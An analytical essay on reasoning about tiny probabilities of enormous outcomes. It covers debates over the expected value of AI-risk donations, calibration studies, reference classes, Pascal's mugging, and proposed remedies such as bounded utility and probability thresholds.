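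A donor needs to know only whether the effect is large enough to beat the alternative, not which of Matthews's numbers is right. Alexander quotes an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a $15,000 donation to good health charities provides about 300 years of healthy life, so $1,000 would provide about 20. The future Bostrom describes contains 10⁵⁴ years of life, so $1,000 spent on AI risk would do more good on average if it raised the chance of that future by more than 2 × 10⁻⁵³.

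| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Compared with $1,000 for health |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10³⁵ | Vastly better |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0.2 (20 years of life) | The same |
| 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | Vastly worse |

So if we accept Bostrom's number of lives, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁷ could be too high by a factor of a billion billion and the donation to MIRI would still be clearly better. 80,000 Hours used the same kind of argument about doctors. It estimated that a typical doctor saves 4 years of healthy life annually by treating patients but could save 300 by donating a tenth of her salary, so the first figure could be fifty times too low and donating would still save more.

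Not knowing which number is right doesn't help Matthews much either. Suppose a donor gives the 10⁻¹⁷ only one chance in a million of being right and otherwise believes the 10⁻⁶⁵. On average she expects an effect of 10⁻²³, which is still 10²⁹ lives. A commenter under Carey's post argued that uncertainty about a probability reduces to a single probability. Another replied that the 10⁻⁶⁵ was only an example, and that nobody knew how low the range of reasonable estimates went. But as long as the larger number has any real chance of being right, it dominates the average. Matthews could fairly object to letting a number like that decide the question, but he would then be objecting to the use of expected value, and more precision wouldn't remove that objection.

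### A tornado, a meteorite and two lottery wins

Alexander first replied, in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that Matthews's smaller number is absurd. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, he lands on a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his face, with reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the 2016 presidential election and that the researcher has won the Powerball lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplied the probabilities of these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the number he thought Matthews had used.

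| Event | Alexander's probability | A check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado sucks him up | 10⁻¹² per second | Implies 220,000 people a year worldwide |
| Meteorite hits him | 10⁻¹⁶ per second | Implies 22 people a year |
| Terrorists blow him up | 10⁻¹⁵ per second | Implies 220 people a year |
| Trump faces Sanders | 10⁻⁴ | Needs about 1 per cent for each |
| The election is a tie | 10⁻² | Plausible |
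| He wins Powerball twice | 10⁻¹⁶ | One in 100 million each time |
| **All multiplied** | **10⁻⁶⁵** | |

The multiplication is right, but several inputs are doubtful. His rates for people being hit by tornadoes and meteorites are far too high. He also left out some of the coincidences, such as the researcher surviving the fall and the newspaper landing on his face, and including them would make the story even less likely.

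Alexander's post warned people not to make up small probabilities, but its own figure of 10⁻⁴ for a Trump–Sanders election was probably too low by a factor of about 100. Silver gave Trump a 2 per cent chance of the nomination that month, and even with that figure, Sanders would have needed only half a per cent to produce 10⁻⁴. If we use 10 per cent for Trump, near the figure Silver later said he should have given, and guess 10 per cent for Sanders, we get 1 per cent. Trump won his nomination, but Sanders lost his to Hillary Clinton.

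A bigger problem is that multiplying the three per-second rates gives the chance that all three accidents happen in one particular second. The story takes longer than that, and allowing a minute for each accident makes it 216,000 times more likely. Matthews's number had no such time limit, since a donation could help at any point before an AI catastrophe. A fairer comparison could use the chance that the accidents coincide in any second of the next hundred years. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so that chance is around 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. This correction helps Alexander, because Matthews's number is now billions of times smaller than the probability of the silly story.

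Alexander went too far when he wrote that "nothing is ever 10^-66", since any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. But a probability that small is hard to defend for a broad kind of event, such as a research institute doing something useful about AI.

He also pointed out that assigning a tiny probability to an AI catastrophe would not refute Bostrom's argument, because a giant asteroid could also kill everyone, and the yearly probability of that is far above 10⁻⁶⁶. That is true, but a donor would still need to know how much her $1,000 would reduce the risk from asteroids.

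### A million statements about the future

A few days later, Alexander challenged a less extreme estimate, one in a million. A research group had put a calculator online to help people work out how much they should worry about AI, and the lowest probability it offered was 0.01 per cent. Some users complained that they wanted to choose one in a million. One of them said he put the chance of human-level AI arriving at all this century at about that or lower.

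In this second post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander asked what it would take to make a million such statements and be wrong only about once. At 25 statements to a page, a million predictions about technology would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. He also framed the question as a bet in which you win $1 each time you are right and lose $1 million each time you are wrong.

Alexander asks for at most one error in a million statements, which is slightly too strict. If the statements were independent, a perfectly calibrated person would have a 26 per cent chance of making two or more errors. But predictions about technology aren't independent. A superintelligent AI could falsify hundreds of other predictions at once by proving theorems or inventing a way to cool the climate. Errors would therefore tend to come in large batches, and someone could fill many books without a mistake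 and still be badly overconfident. Alexander's main point still holds, because errors should average one in a million.

Alexander thinks almost nobody can do this. In the experiments he cites, people who said they were 99 per cent sure were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Those who claimed a 1 in 100,000 chance of error were wrong 15 per cent of the time, and those who claimed one in a million were wrong 5 per cent of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they claimed.

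These figures go back to experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who also ran the fault-tree study, published in 1977. In one, people chose the more common cause of death in each of more than 100 pairs, such as leukaemia and drowning, and gave the odds that they were right. They were right only about 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and about 85 to 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1. The second result is slightly worse than Alexander reported.

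The researchers worried that people might not understand odds, so they first gave another group a 20-minute lecture on them, but that group was still overconfident. In another version of the experiment, 39 of 42 people were willing to bet money on their most confident answers, at odds that would have lost them money overall.

Later studies have often found overconfidence on general-knowledge questions, but expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or none. Gigerenzer and others have argued that experimenters tend to choose tricky questions, and that overconfidence shrinks when the questions are a random sample. There is also much less evidence about million-to-one claims than about ordinary overconfidence, because most later experimenters asked for percentages and didn't distinguish between "99.99" and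 "99.9999". The 5 per cent figure is therefore not well established. The safer conclusion is that people's extreme odds are unreliable when they have had no feedback, as is the case for forecasters of unprecedented disasters.

Alexander found another example in a survey of about 1,400 readers of LessWrong. Around 80 were at least 99.9 per cent sure that there is intelligent alien life elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9 per cent sure that there isn't. One of the two groups must be wrong, so at least 80 or so of these 250 people were wrong about something they had given themselves at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about.

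We can't work out from this what probability the sceptics should have given. People in the 1977 experiment chose between two causes of death, either of which could easily have been the more common one. A new kind of catastrophe might deserve a far lower starting probability than either answer did.

Alexander estimated the risk using a 2014 survey of highly cited AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. The researchers gave a more than 70 per cent chance of human-level AI within a century, a 50 per cent chance that it would lead to superintelligence, and a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. Alexander multiplied all three and got about 4 per cent. But he had described the 10 per cent as conditional on human-level AI, not on superintelligence, so he shouldn't have included the 50 per cent. Leaving it out gives about 7 per cent.

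Alexander's most useful argument against one in a million was that even an unlikely route to human-level AI can have a higher probability than that. Suppose today's researchers can't build one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that genetic engineering produces tens of thousands of extraordinary geniuses, and a 1 per cent chance that they could then do it. That route alone has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In his other example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that a human brain is mostly a scaled-up rat brain, and a 10 per cent chance that researchers can match a rat, the route has a probability of 1 in 100. A sceptic who says "one in a million" therefore has to put every such route below one in a million, including any he hasn't thought of. The sceptic can still reply that Alexander's 1 and 10 per cent are just round numbers, and that 1 per cent is too high for an idea if the only reason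 for it is that someone thought of the idea.

### When a tiny probability is easy to justify

Alexander accepts some one-in-a-million claims. For example, anyone can fill 27 books with true statements about a lottery by writing, for each ticket holder, that this person will not win. Alexander compares this to throwing darts at a target that is red except for a millionth of its area, where even a bad player can be almost certain of hitting red.

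Very specific hypotheses are similar. If someone invents a detailed religion with a particular god, an atheist doesn't have to give it a 50 per cent chance just because it is either true or false. The inventor could have made up countless other religions, and they can't all be likely. The same reasoning applies to a claim that a named company's AI will take over the world on a particular Tuesday, but not to the claim that some AI will do so this century.

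People can also justify small probabilities by counting. In *Risk*, Gardner reports the astronomer Clark Chapman's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance that a doomsday asteroid will take humanity by surprise in the next century. Very large asteroids are rare, and smaller ones hit more often, so an astronomer can base an estimate on more than a feeling that it probably won't happen.

Alexander asks whether he could give Pythagoras' theorem less than a one-in-a-million chance of being disproved next year. He supposes that there are 5,000 great theorems, known for an average of 200 years each, which makes a million theorem-years without a disproof. By the 3/n rule, this only limits the risk to about 3 in a million a year, not quite one in a million. The sample is also biased, because a disproved theorem would no longer be on the list.

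Alexander suggests two other calculations that give even smaller numbers. Pythagoras' theorem has about 300 proofs, so if each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are wrong would be 10⁻³⁰⁰. Or if a million mathematicians read a proof and each had a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that they all missed it would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but mathematicians share training and assumptions, so they can make the same mistakes, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers got the same difficult inputs wrong. We should be extremely confident in the theorem, but we can't work out how confident from these calculations.

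His example from finance is a better warning. A group of investment bankers designed a trading strategy and estimated a one in 10¹³⁵ chance that it would miss its targets in a given year. It missed them the following year, when the 2007 financial crisis began.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

To test whether someone is usually right about claims like this one, we have to decide which claims are like it. Statisticians call the set of similar cases a comparison class, or reference class, and different choices can give very different answers. Alexander's example is Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the presidency in 2016. Comparing her with all eligible Americans, of whom there were about 150 million, would suggest 1 in 150 million. Comparing her with women in past elections would suggest less than 1 in 50, since no woman had won any of some 50 elections. Comparing her with candidates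 who had the same lead in the polls would suggest 50 per cent, since about half of them won.

The polls are clearly the best of the three, because they measure something that affects who wins, and there are past candidates to count. It is harder to find a class like that for AI. Here are three that people have suggested:

| Comparison class | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
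| Experts who dismissed a new technology | Rutherford, Wilbur Wright and Lalande were soon wrong | "It won't happen" is a risky prediction |
| Industrial and scientific revolutions | Progress slowed each time | AI progress will slow down too |
| Earlier human species | *Homo sapiens* outlived its relatives | A cleverer rival could replace us |

Alexander gives three examples of experts who underestimated a technology. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, and he and his brother flew two years later. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande called hot air balloons impossible less than a year before one flew. Alexander picked these examples because the experts were wrong. To get an error rate, he would also need to count all the experts who correctly said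 that something wouldn't work, and nobody remembers most of those predictions.

The second comes from *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a later essay by Brian Chau in From the New World that defends very low estimates of AI risk. Chau complains that people on all sides assume an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1 per cent chance, just because smaller disasters have happened. He is right that no such minimum exists. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. A forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent will greatly overestimate the chance of events like these.

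Chau's coins are independent, but he argues that large, complicated systems often behave similarly. His example is whether a network with randomly linked points has a route that passes through every point exactly once. A network of 1,000 points almost certainly has no such route if each point has an average of 5 links, and almost certainly has one if the average is 15. Only a narrow range of averages in between gives a probability that isn't close to 0 or 1.

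That is a good reason not to assume that middling probabilities are sensible. But someone who doesn't know whether the network has 5 links per point or 15 should put the chance of a route at about 50 per cent, even though the true answer is almost certainly yes or almost certainly no. Similarly, AI takeover might be nearly impossible or nearly inevitable, and a forecaster who isn't sure which should give a number in between. To justify one in a million, she would need evidence that we are well short of the point where takeover becomes likely.

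Chau argues that every industrial and scientific revolution so far has run into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence. This history is relevant, but there have been only a handful of such revolutions, and even ten cases without an exception would leave an upper limit of roughly 26 per cent on the chance that the next one is different. None of them involved machines that could do research, so the comparison may leave out what matters most. One of his readers asked why the fate of the other early humans, the third class in the table, doesn't count as evidence. It does, but it is a single case, and *Homo sapiens*, unlike AI, was not designed to be useful to the Neanderthals or anyone else.

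Chau also responds to the objection that any argument for a tiny probability might contain a mistake. He thinks that once an argument has plenty of evidence behind it, critics should have to produce contrary evidence or point to a definite flaw. This is close to komponisto's position on the LHC, and it is more convincing when the evidence comes from cosmic rays than when it comes from a short list of industrial revolutions.

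### The catastrophe, the research and the donation

Matthews and his critics were often talking about different probabilities. One is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Another is the chance that safety research prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Matthews's two numbers were about neither of these. They were about the difference that a single $1,000 donation makes, which is roughly:

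chance of catastrophe × chance that the research prevents it × the donation's share of the research

For example, suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if nobody works on safety, and a billion dollars of research would have a 1 per cent chance of preventing that. A $1,000 donation pays for a millionth of the research. If every dollar is equally effective, the donation lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in a billion. That is 100 million times Matthews's larger number. To get 10⁻⁶⁵ instead, the 10 per cent and 1 per cent would have to be replaced by probabilities that multiply to 10⁻⁵⁹.

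With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion reduction saves 8 lives in expectation, which is far more than 20 years of healthy life, even without counting future generations. If a sceptic replaces both the 10 per cent and the 1 per cent with 1 in 1,000, the figure falls to 0.008 lives, and health charities do more good unless future generations count. All these inputs are invented, but people can argue about numbers like these without having to tell 10⁻¹⁷ from 10⁻⁶⁵.

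Alexander's million-statement test works well against someone who gives the catastrophe itself a one-in-a-million chance, but not against someone who gives a tiny chance that one donation will prevent it. Anyone could write a million true statements of the form "this $1,000 won't be what saves the world", just as anyone could list a million people who won't win the lottery. Alexander's second reply therefore doesn't answer Matthews's original objection.

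Carey's reply has a similar gap. Matthews had doubted whether human-level AI is possible, whether intelligence alone would give a computer power over people, and whether AIs would act as agents or just as tools. Carey answered that when we are uncertain about such questions, our guesses should be near 50 per cent, not near zero. That is reasonable for each question separately. But as one commenter noted, nobody would give a $1,000 donation even a 25 per cent chance of success, so we have to calculate the donation's effect rather than assume a probability near 50 per cent.

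Small effects aren't a reason to give up, though. Carey quotes Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, who put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Wiblin said he had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering for combining a low probability with a high payoff.

In April 2026 Matthews published a retraction, *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026). He calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong to dismiss the technology, and says he now takes the predictions of the people he met in 2015 much more seriously. (He now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.) By October, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) was reporting that AI insiders had been sharing "alarmingly high" estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. These developments count heavily against the commenter's one-in-a-million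 estimate for human-level AI this century. They don't settle Matthews's objection about precision, which he doesn't revisit.

A commenter called Henry argued under the EA Forum copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* that AI companies would have done much of the safety research anyway, because customers want reliable products. Others replied that the movement had helped create government safety institutes and independent testing groups. But one of these critics thought a stronger objection was that early safety advocates might have started the race to build powerful AI sooner and sped it up, for instance by helping OpenAI get started. *The Economist* makes a similar criticism in a leader that appears in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. It credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI progress, but says they have probably sped it up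 by creating more labs.

Matthews had raised the possibility that AI safety work could make things worse in 2015, when he worried that the only way to do it was to do more AI research. Carey replied that people could also lobby politicians or study how fast AI was likely to improve, and that it would be odd if all of these activities made things worse. That is a fair answer, but a donor needs to know whether the particular work she is paying for does.

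Matthews's argument is stronger if it includes the possibility that a donation does harm. Suppose a donation has 6 chances in 10¹⁷ of preventing extinction and 5 chances in 10¹⁷ of causing it. The net reduction in the chance of extinction is 10⁻¹⁷, and multiplying by the 10⁵² lives at stake gives 10³⁵ expected lives saved. If the chance of causing extinction is really 7 in 10¹⁷, the same donation leads to an expected loss of 10³⁵ lives. An error of less than a factor of two turns the expected gain into an equal loss, and the donor can't make up for it by pointing out how many lives are at stake.

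## Pascal's mugging: a tiny chance of an enormous loss

Matthews's wizard, who asks for $10 to stop human extinction with a spell, resembles the stranger in an older thought experiment, Yudkowsky's (2007) *Pascal's Mugging*. The stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Almost nobody would pay. But the threat has some probability above zero, and if the number of people is large enough, the expected number of deaths is enormous even after multiplying by that probability. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore hand over the money.

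The name comes from Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. One common reply is that different gods might reward different beliefs, so the infinite rewards cancel out. This reply is harder to use against the mugger's argument, because all the numbers in it are finite.

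### Raising the stake faster than the doubt

The mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, the tower is about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

Yudkowsky chose this number to show a problem with a standard way of assigning probabilities, which makes a hypothesis less likely the longer its shortest full description is. Each extra bit of description halves the probability, so 20 bits reduce it to about one in a million. A description of about 332 bits would cancel out a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But numbers can grow far faster than their descriptions, so with only a few more symbols the mugger can name a number too large for this penalty to offset.

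For example, suppose the listener divides her probability by a billion every time the mugger makes a bigger claim, while he adds one zero to the exponent:

| Lives at stake | Listener's probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁸² |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁹⁷³ |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁹⁹⁶⁴ |

She becomes a billion times more sceptical at each step, but the threatened loss grows by an even larger factor. The problem arises even without a mugger, because anyone who adds up the expected value of every possibility, however strange, gets a sum that grows without limit and can't be used to compare two actions. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that calculated this way, since it would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger.

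Bostrom (2009) told the story in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue with much smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal back more tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, or 20,000 livres, but Pascal replies that this is much less believable than a promise of 100 livres.

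The mugger changes his offer. He claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal had the right answer at first, when he lowered the probability as the promise grew. He lost once he agreed to a single probability for promises of any size, because the mugger could then promise enough to outweigh it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem, since Yudkowsky would give a stranger's claim to magic powers less than one chance in 10¹⁸. The mugger would need a number like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ to overcome that scepticism.

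### Could anyone be that sure he is lying?

When Pascal says that the probability is very low, the mugger reminds him that "we are all fallible". This is the accuracy requirement, which the mugger in Yudkowsky's later essay states in full when he asks whether anyone could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong about only one of them. Nobody could pass this test, which is Alexander's million-statement test with a larger number.

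If the listener concludes that she should never give anything a probability below one in a billion, the mugger can promise to save 100 billion lives, and she will expect to save 100 lives for five dollars. However low she sets the minimum, he can get the same result by promising to save more lives.

Yudkowsky admits that he would fail the test, but still refuses to pay. He says our general tendency to make mistakes can't raise the probability of every claim, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose ten billion muggers each name a different number as the exact number of people in the world above ours. At most one of them can be right, but if each claim had a probability of one in a billion, the probabilities would add up to 1,000 per cent. Most of these claims must therefore have a probability far below one in a billion, even though people are wrong much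 more often than that.

So the accuracy requirement can't apply to every made-up claim. Yudkowsky says a hypothesis must meet some condition before we worry about being overconfident in rejecting it, but he doesn't say what the condition is. A reasonable condition would be that there is some evidence for the hypothesis or a known way for it to come true, which is the case for human-level AI but not for the mugger's magic.

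Another reply is that paying might be just as likely to kill all those people as to save them. One commenter under the original essay thought the two possibilities would cancel out, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. The mugger's argument works even if paying is only slightly more likely to save them than to kill them. Suppose that paying has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people, and that its chance of killing them is smaller by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻⁵⁶, which still gives an expected 10⁴⁴ lives saved.

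### Making larger claims less probable

Two days after Yudkowsky's first essay, the economist Robin Hanson proposed in a comment that larger claims should start with lower probabilities. If the fates of N people depend on one person's decision, very few people can be in that person's position. Someone who doesn't yet know her place in the world should therefore put her chance of being the one who decides at around 1/N. Multiplying that chance by N lives gives about one life, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

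The drawback is that no evidence could ever persuade her. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When the listener refuses, he tears open the sky and shows her the controls of the universe. She still refuses, because overcoming a prior probability of one in a googolplex would take around 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than a brain could take in. A colleague then finds simple equations that perfectly fit everything telescopes have recorded. The listener has to reject these too, because if they were true, humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

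Yudkowsky found a partial solution. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the listener's probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion/N. Multiplying by N gives a billion expected lives, so she pays, although she is still almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky thought this seemed too clever. If he saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that his original probability had been wrong. But he had no better general rule than Hanson's penalty combined with the older penalty for complicated hypotheses. He kept the older penalty because, at a probability of exactly 1/N, paying the mugger five dollars would still save one expected life, which is well worth the money.

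The penalty doesn't rule out a large influence on the real future. Yudkowsky uses 10⁸⁰ centuries of life as a very rough figure for what the galaxies we could reach might contain. On Hanson's reasoning, the prior probability of being one of the hundred billion or so humans whose actions decide that future is about 10⁻⁶⁸. It takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome a prior that low, and a person's eyes send her brain about a million bits every second. Looking around the room is enough to convince her that she lives on Earth. Hanson's penalty can therefore defeat the mugger's argument without ruling out Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives.

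It may not stop every mugger, though. *Tactics against antipascal mugging*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that a mugger could threaten to make one person suffer 3↑↑↑3 times as intensely. Only one person's fate would be at stake, so an argument about how few people can control the fates of many wouldn't apply. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post that defends assigning lower probabilities to larger effects, admits that a person who does this may still accept some long shots.

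### Treating the claim as a bad measurement

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different adjustment in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. With that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

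The same idea works when both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the prior and τ is the standard deviation of the error, then:

adjusted estimate = (prior mean/σ² + estimate/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

GiveWell illustrates this with two people's heights. The prior has a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3, while the measurement error has a standard deviation of 30. Allan is measured at 100 inches and Bob at 20. The formula gives 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob, so the fivefold difference in the measurements almost disappears.

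To apply this to the mugger, Karnofsky measures the value of actions in units where the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims a value of X, and the error in such a wild claim has a standard deviation of about X too. The formula then gives X/(X² + 1), which gets smaller as the claim gets larger. Someone who instead gives every claim a 0.01 per cent chance of being true becomes more impressed as X grows:

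| Claimed value X | Value at a fixed 0.01% chance | Karnofsky's adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

Karnofsky is right that people should adjust rough estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option often has the highest estimate partly because someone overestimated it, and rough estimates are more likely to be far too high.

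But Karnofsky's answer to the mugger depends on a normal prior, a bell curve that gives extreme values almost no probability. It puts the chance that an action is worth 40 standard deviations or more below 10⁻³⁴⁹, which nobody could have learned from experience. If a donor instead thinks that one action in a million is worth a million units, that possibility alone adds 1 unit to the expected value of an action picked at random, a million times the figure in the last row. The result also depends on letting the error grow with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, and the mugger could make it as high as he liked by claiming a larger X.

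Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who wrote about the LHC, raised the first problem in a comment. He accepted adjusting towards a prior, but said that the right distribution for the mugger is neither normal nor log-normal (a similar curve with a longer tail). Karnofsky complained that the LHC paper used a method he rejects in its argument that even a 10 per cent chance of being right was enough to matter. That reasoning works for a collider, but people who applied it to a 0.01 per cent chance would pay the mugger.

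### A ceiling on value

Many economists avoid the problem by putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can count, an approach called bounded utility. For example, suppose the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + 10 billion). Saving one life has a utility of about one ten-billionth, and saving any number of lives has a utility below 1. If the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, his offer is worth at most a millionth as much as saving one life for certain, however many lives he promises to save.

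However, a person with this utility function becomes extremely cautious once a lot is at stake. Saving a trillion lives for certain has a utility of 0.9901. A 99 per cent chance of saving any larger number has an expected utility of at most 0.99, so she would choose the certain trillion even if the gamble could save a trillion trillion lives. A ceiling on losses has the opposite effect, because once a disaster is bad enough, she hardly cares whether it gets a thousand times worse.

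Her choices can also depend on people she can't affect. Suppose she can save 100 billion lives for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of saving a trillion. If nobody else exists, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.91 and the gamble 0.59, so she chooses the certain option. Now suppose a trillion people live in a distant galaxy, beyond her influence. If she includes them in the total, the certain option adds 0.0009 to its expected utility and the gamble adds 0.0030, so she gambles. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because she might need to find out how many people lived in ancient Egypt, and how well they lived, before deciding what to do today.

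### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another approach is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below a discounting threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, and men of that age don't worry about dying that day. His contemporary, the mathematician Condorcet, proposed a lower threshold, and the twentieth-century mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million for everyday life.

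Any of these thresholds would defeat Bostrom's mugger, but they would also rule out sensible precautions. Buffon's would let a government ignore a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing everyone, which with eight billion people alive amounts to 400,000 expected deaths. Even Borel's would let it ignore a risk amounting to nearly 8,000 expected deaths.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, criticises two contemporary philosophers' attempts to justify thresholds. One of them, Nicholas Smith, points out that people have limited time and can't work out probabilities precisely. He argues that since everyone may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, a realistic rule must also let people ignore outcomes whose probability is nearly zero. Wilkinson replies that the new cut-off would need some tolerance too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore everything. Smith also prefers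 a version in which the threshold can vary, so that in any choice with finitely many outcomes it is lower than the probability of the least likely one. Under that version Pascal, who faces only two outcomes, couldn't ignore the unlikely one.

Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but each of us lives only once. If Pascal accepted an independent bet with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of winning every second for 80 years, he would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever winning. Wilkinson answers that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but many people make moral decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their unlikely bets will succeed. This is a good answer if the bets are independent, but it fails for the mugger's offer, because everyone who pays him loses if magic doesn't exist.

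*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* also looks for a principled cut-off. It suggests that very small probabilities violate an unstated assumption of expected utility theory, but says the exact cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary.

A more serious problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely someone describes it, just as an exact bridge hand is less likely than the kind of hand it belongs to. Suppose a disaster that would kill everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and an analyst divides it into a million equally likely variants by place, date and time. Each variant has a probability of one in a billion. Someone who ignores any variant less likely than one in a million will ignore them all, and therefore ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies.

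One repair is to start with the worst variant and add up probabilities while moving towards milder ones, ignoring variants only until the total reaches the threshold. In the example, that means ignoring the worst thousand variants and counting the other 999,000. This works better than the more obvious repair, which is to treat all equally bad variants as one outcome. That restores the probability of 1 in 1,000 when the variants are equally bad, but it fails if each one kills a slightly different number of people.

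Risks can also be divided over time. If a factory has a 1 in 2 million chance of destroying a town each day, a manager who ignores risks below 1 in a million can ignore it every day. Over 50 years, the risk adds up to about 0.9 per cent. To avoid this, he has to apply the threshold to the factory's whole life instead of one day. That is sensible, but he must then decide how much to group together before he can apply the threshold, and a different grouping may lead to a different answer.

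### Reckless or timid

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any principle for refusing long shots has some serious drawback. They imagine a woman on her deathbed who receives a ticket from God for one extra year of life, guaranteed. She can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten extra years, and can keep swapping, each time getting ten times as many years at 99.9 per cent of her previous chance. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting any extra life is about 2 in 10²², and she will almost certainly die that night.

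Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory for choosing between such tickets must have one of three defects. A reckless theory implies that people should give up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of something huge. A timid theory implies that someone may reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

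Maximizing expected value is reckless, while bounded utility and fixed thresholds are timid. With a threshold of one in a million, for example, someone would choose a chance just above the threshold of saving one person over a chance just below it of saving everyone. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to defend thresholds against the series of swaps by discounting twice, arguing that each drop in probability is itself too small to count. But if each drop is too small to matter and all of them together matter enormously, this defense runs into another version of the splitting problem.

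Hanson and Karnofsky avoid the three-way choice because they address what probability to give the mugger's claim, whereas Beckstead and Thomas ask what to do once the probabilities are known. If someone ran an honest lottery with 10 quadrillion tickets and a prize of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, neither man's adjustment would help Pascal decide whether to give up one day of his life for a ticket.

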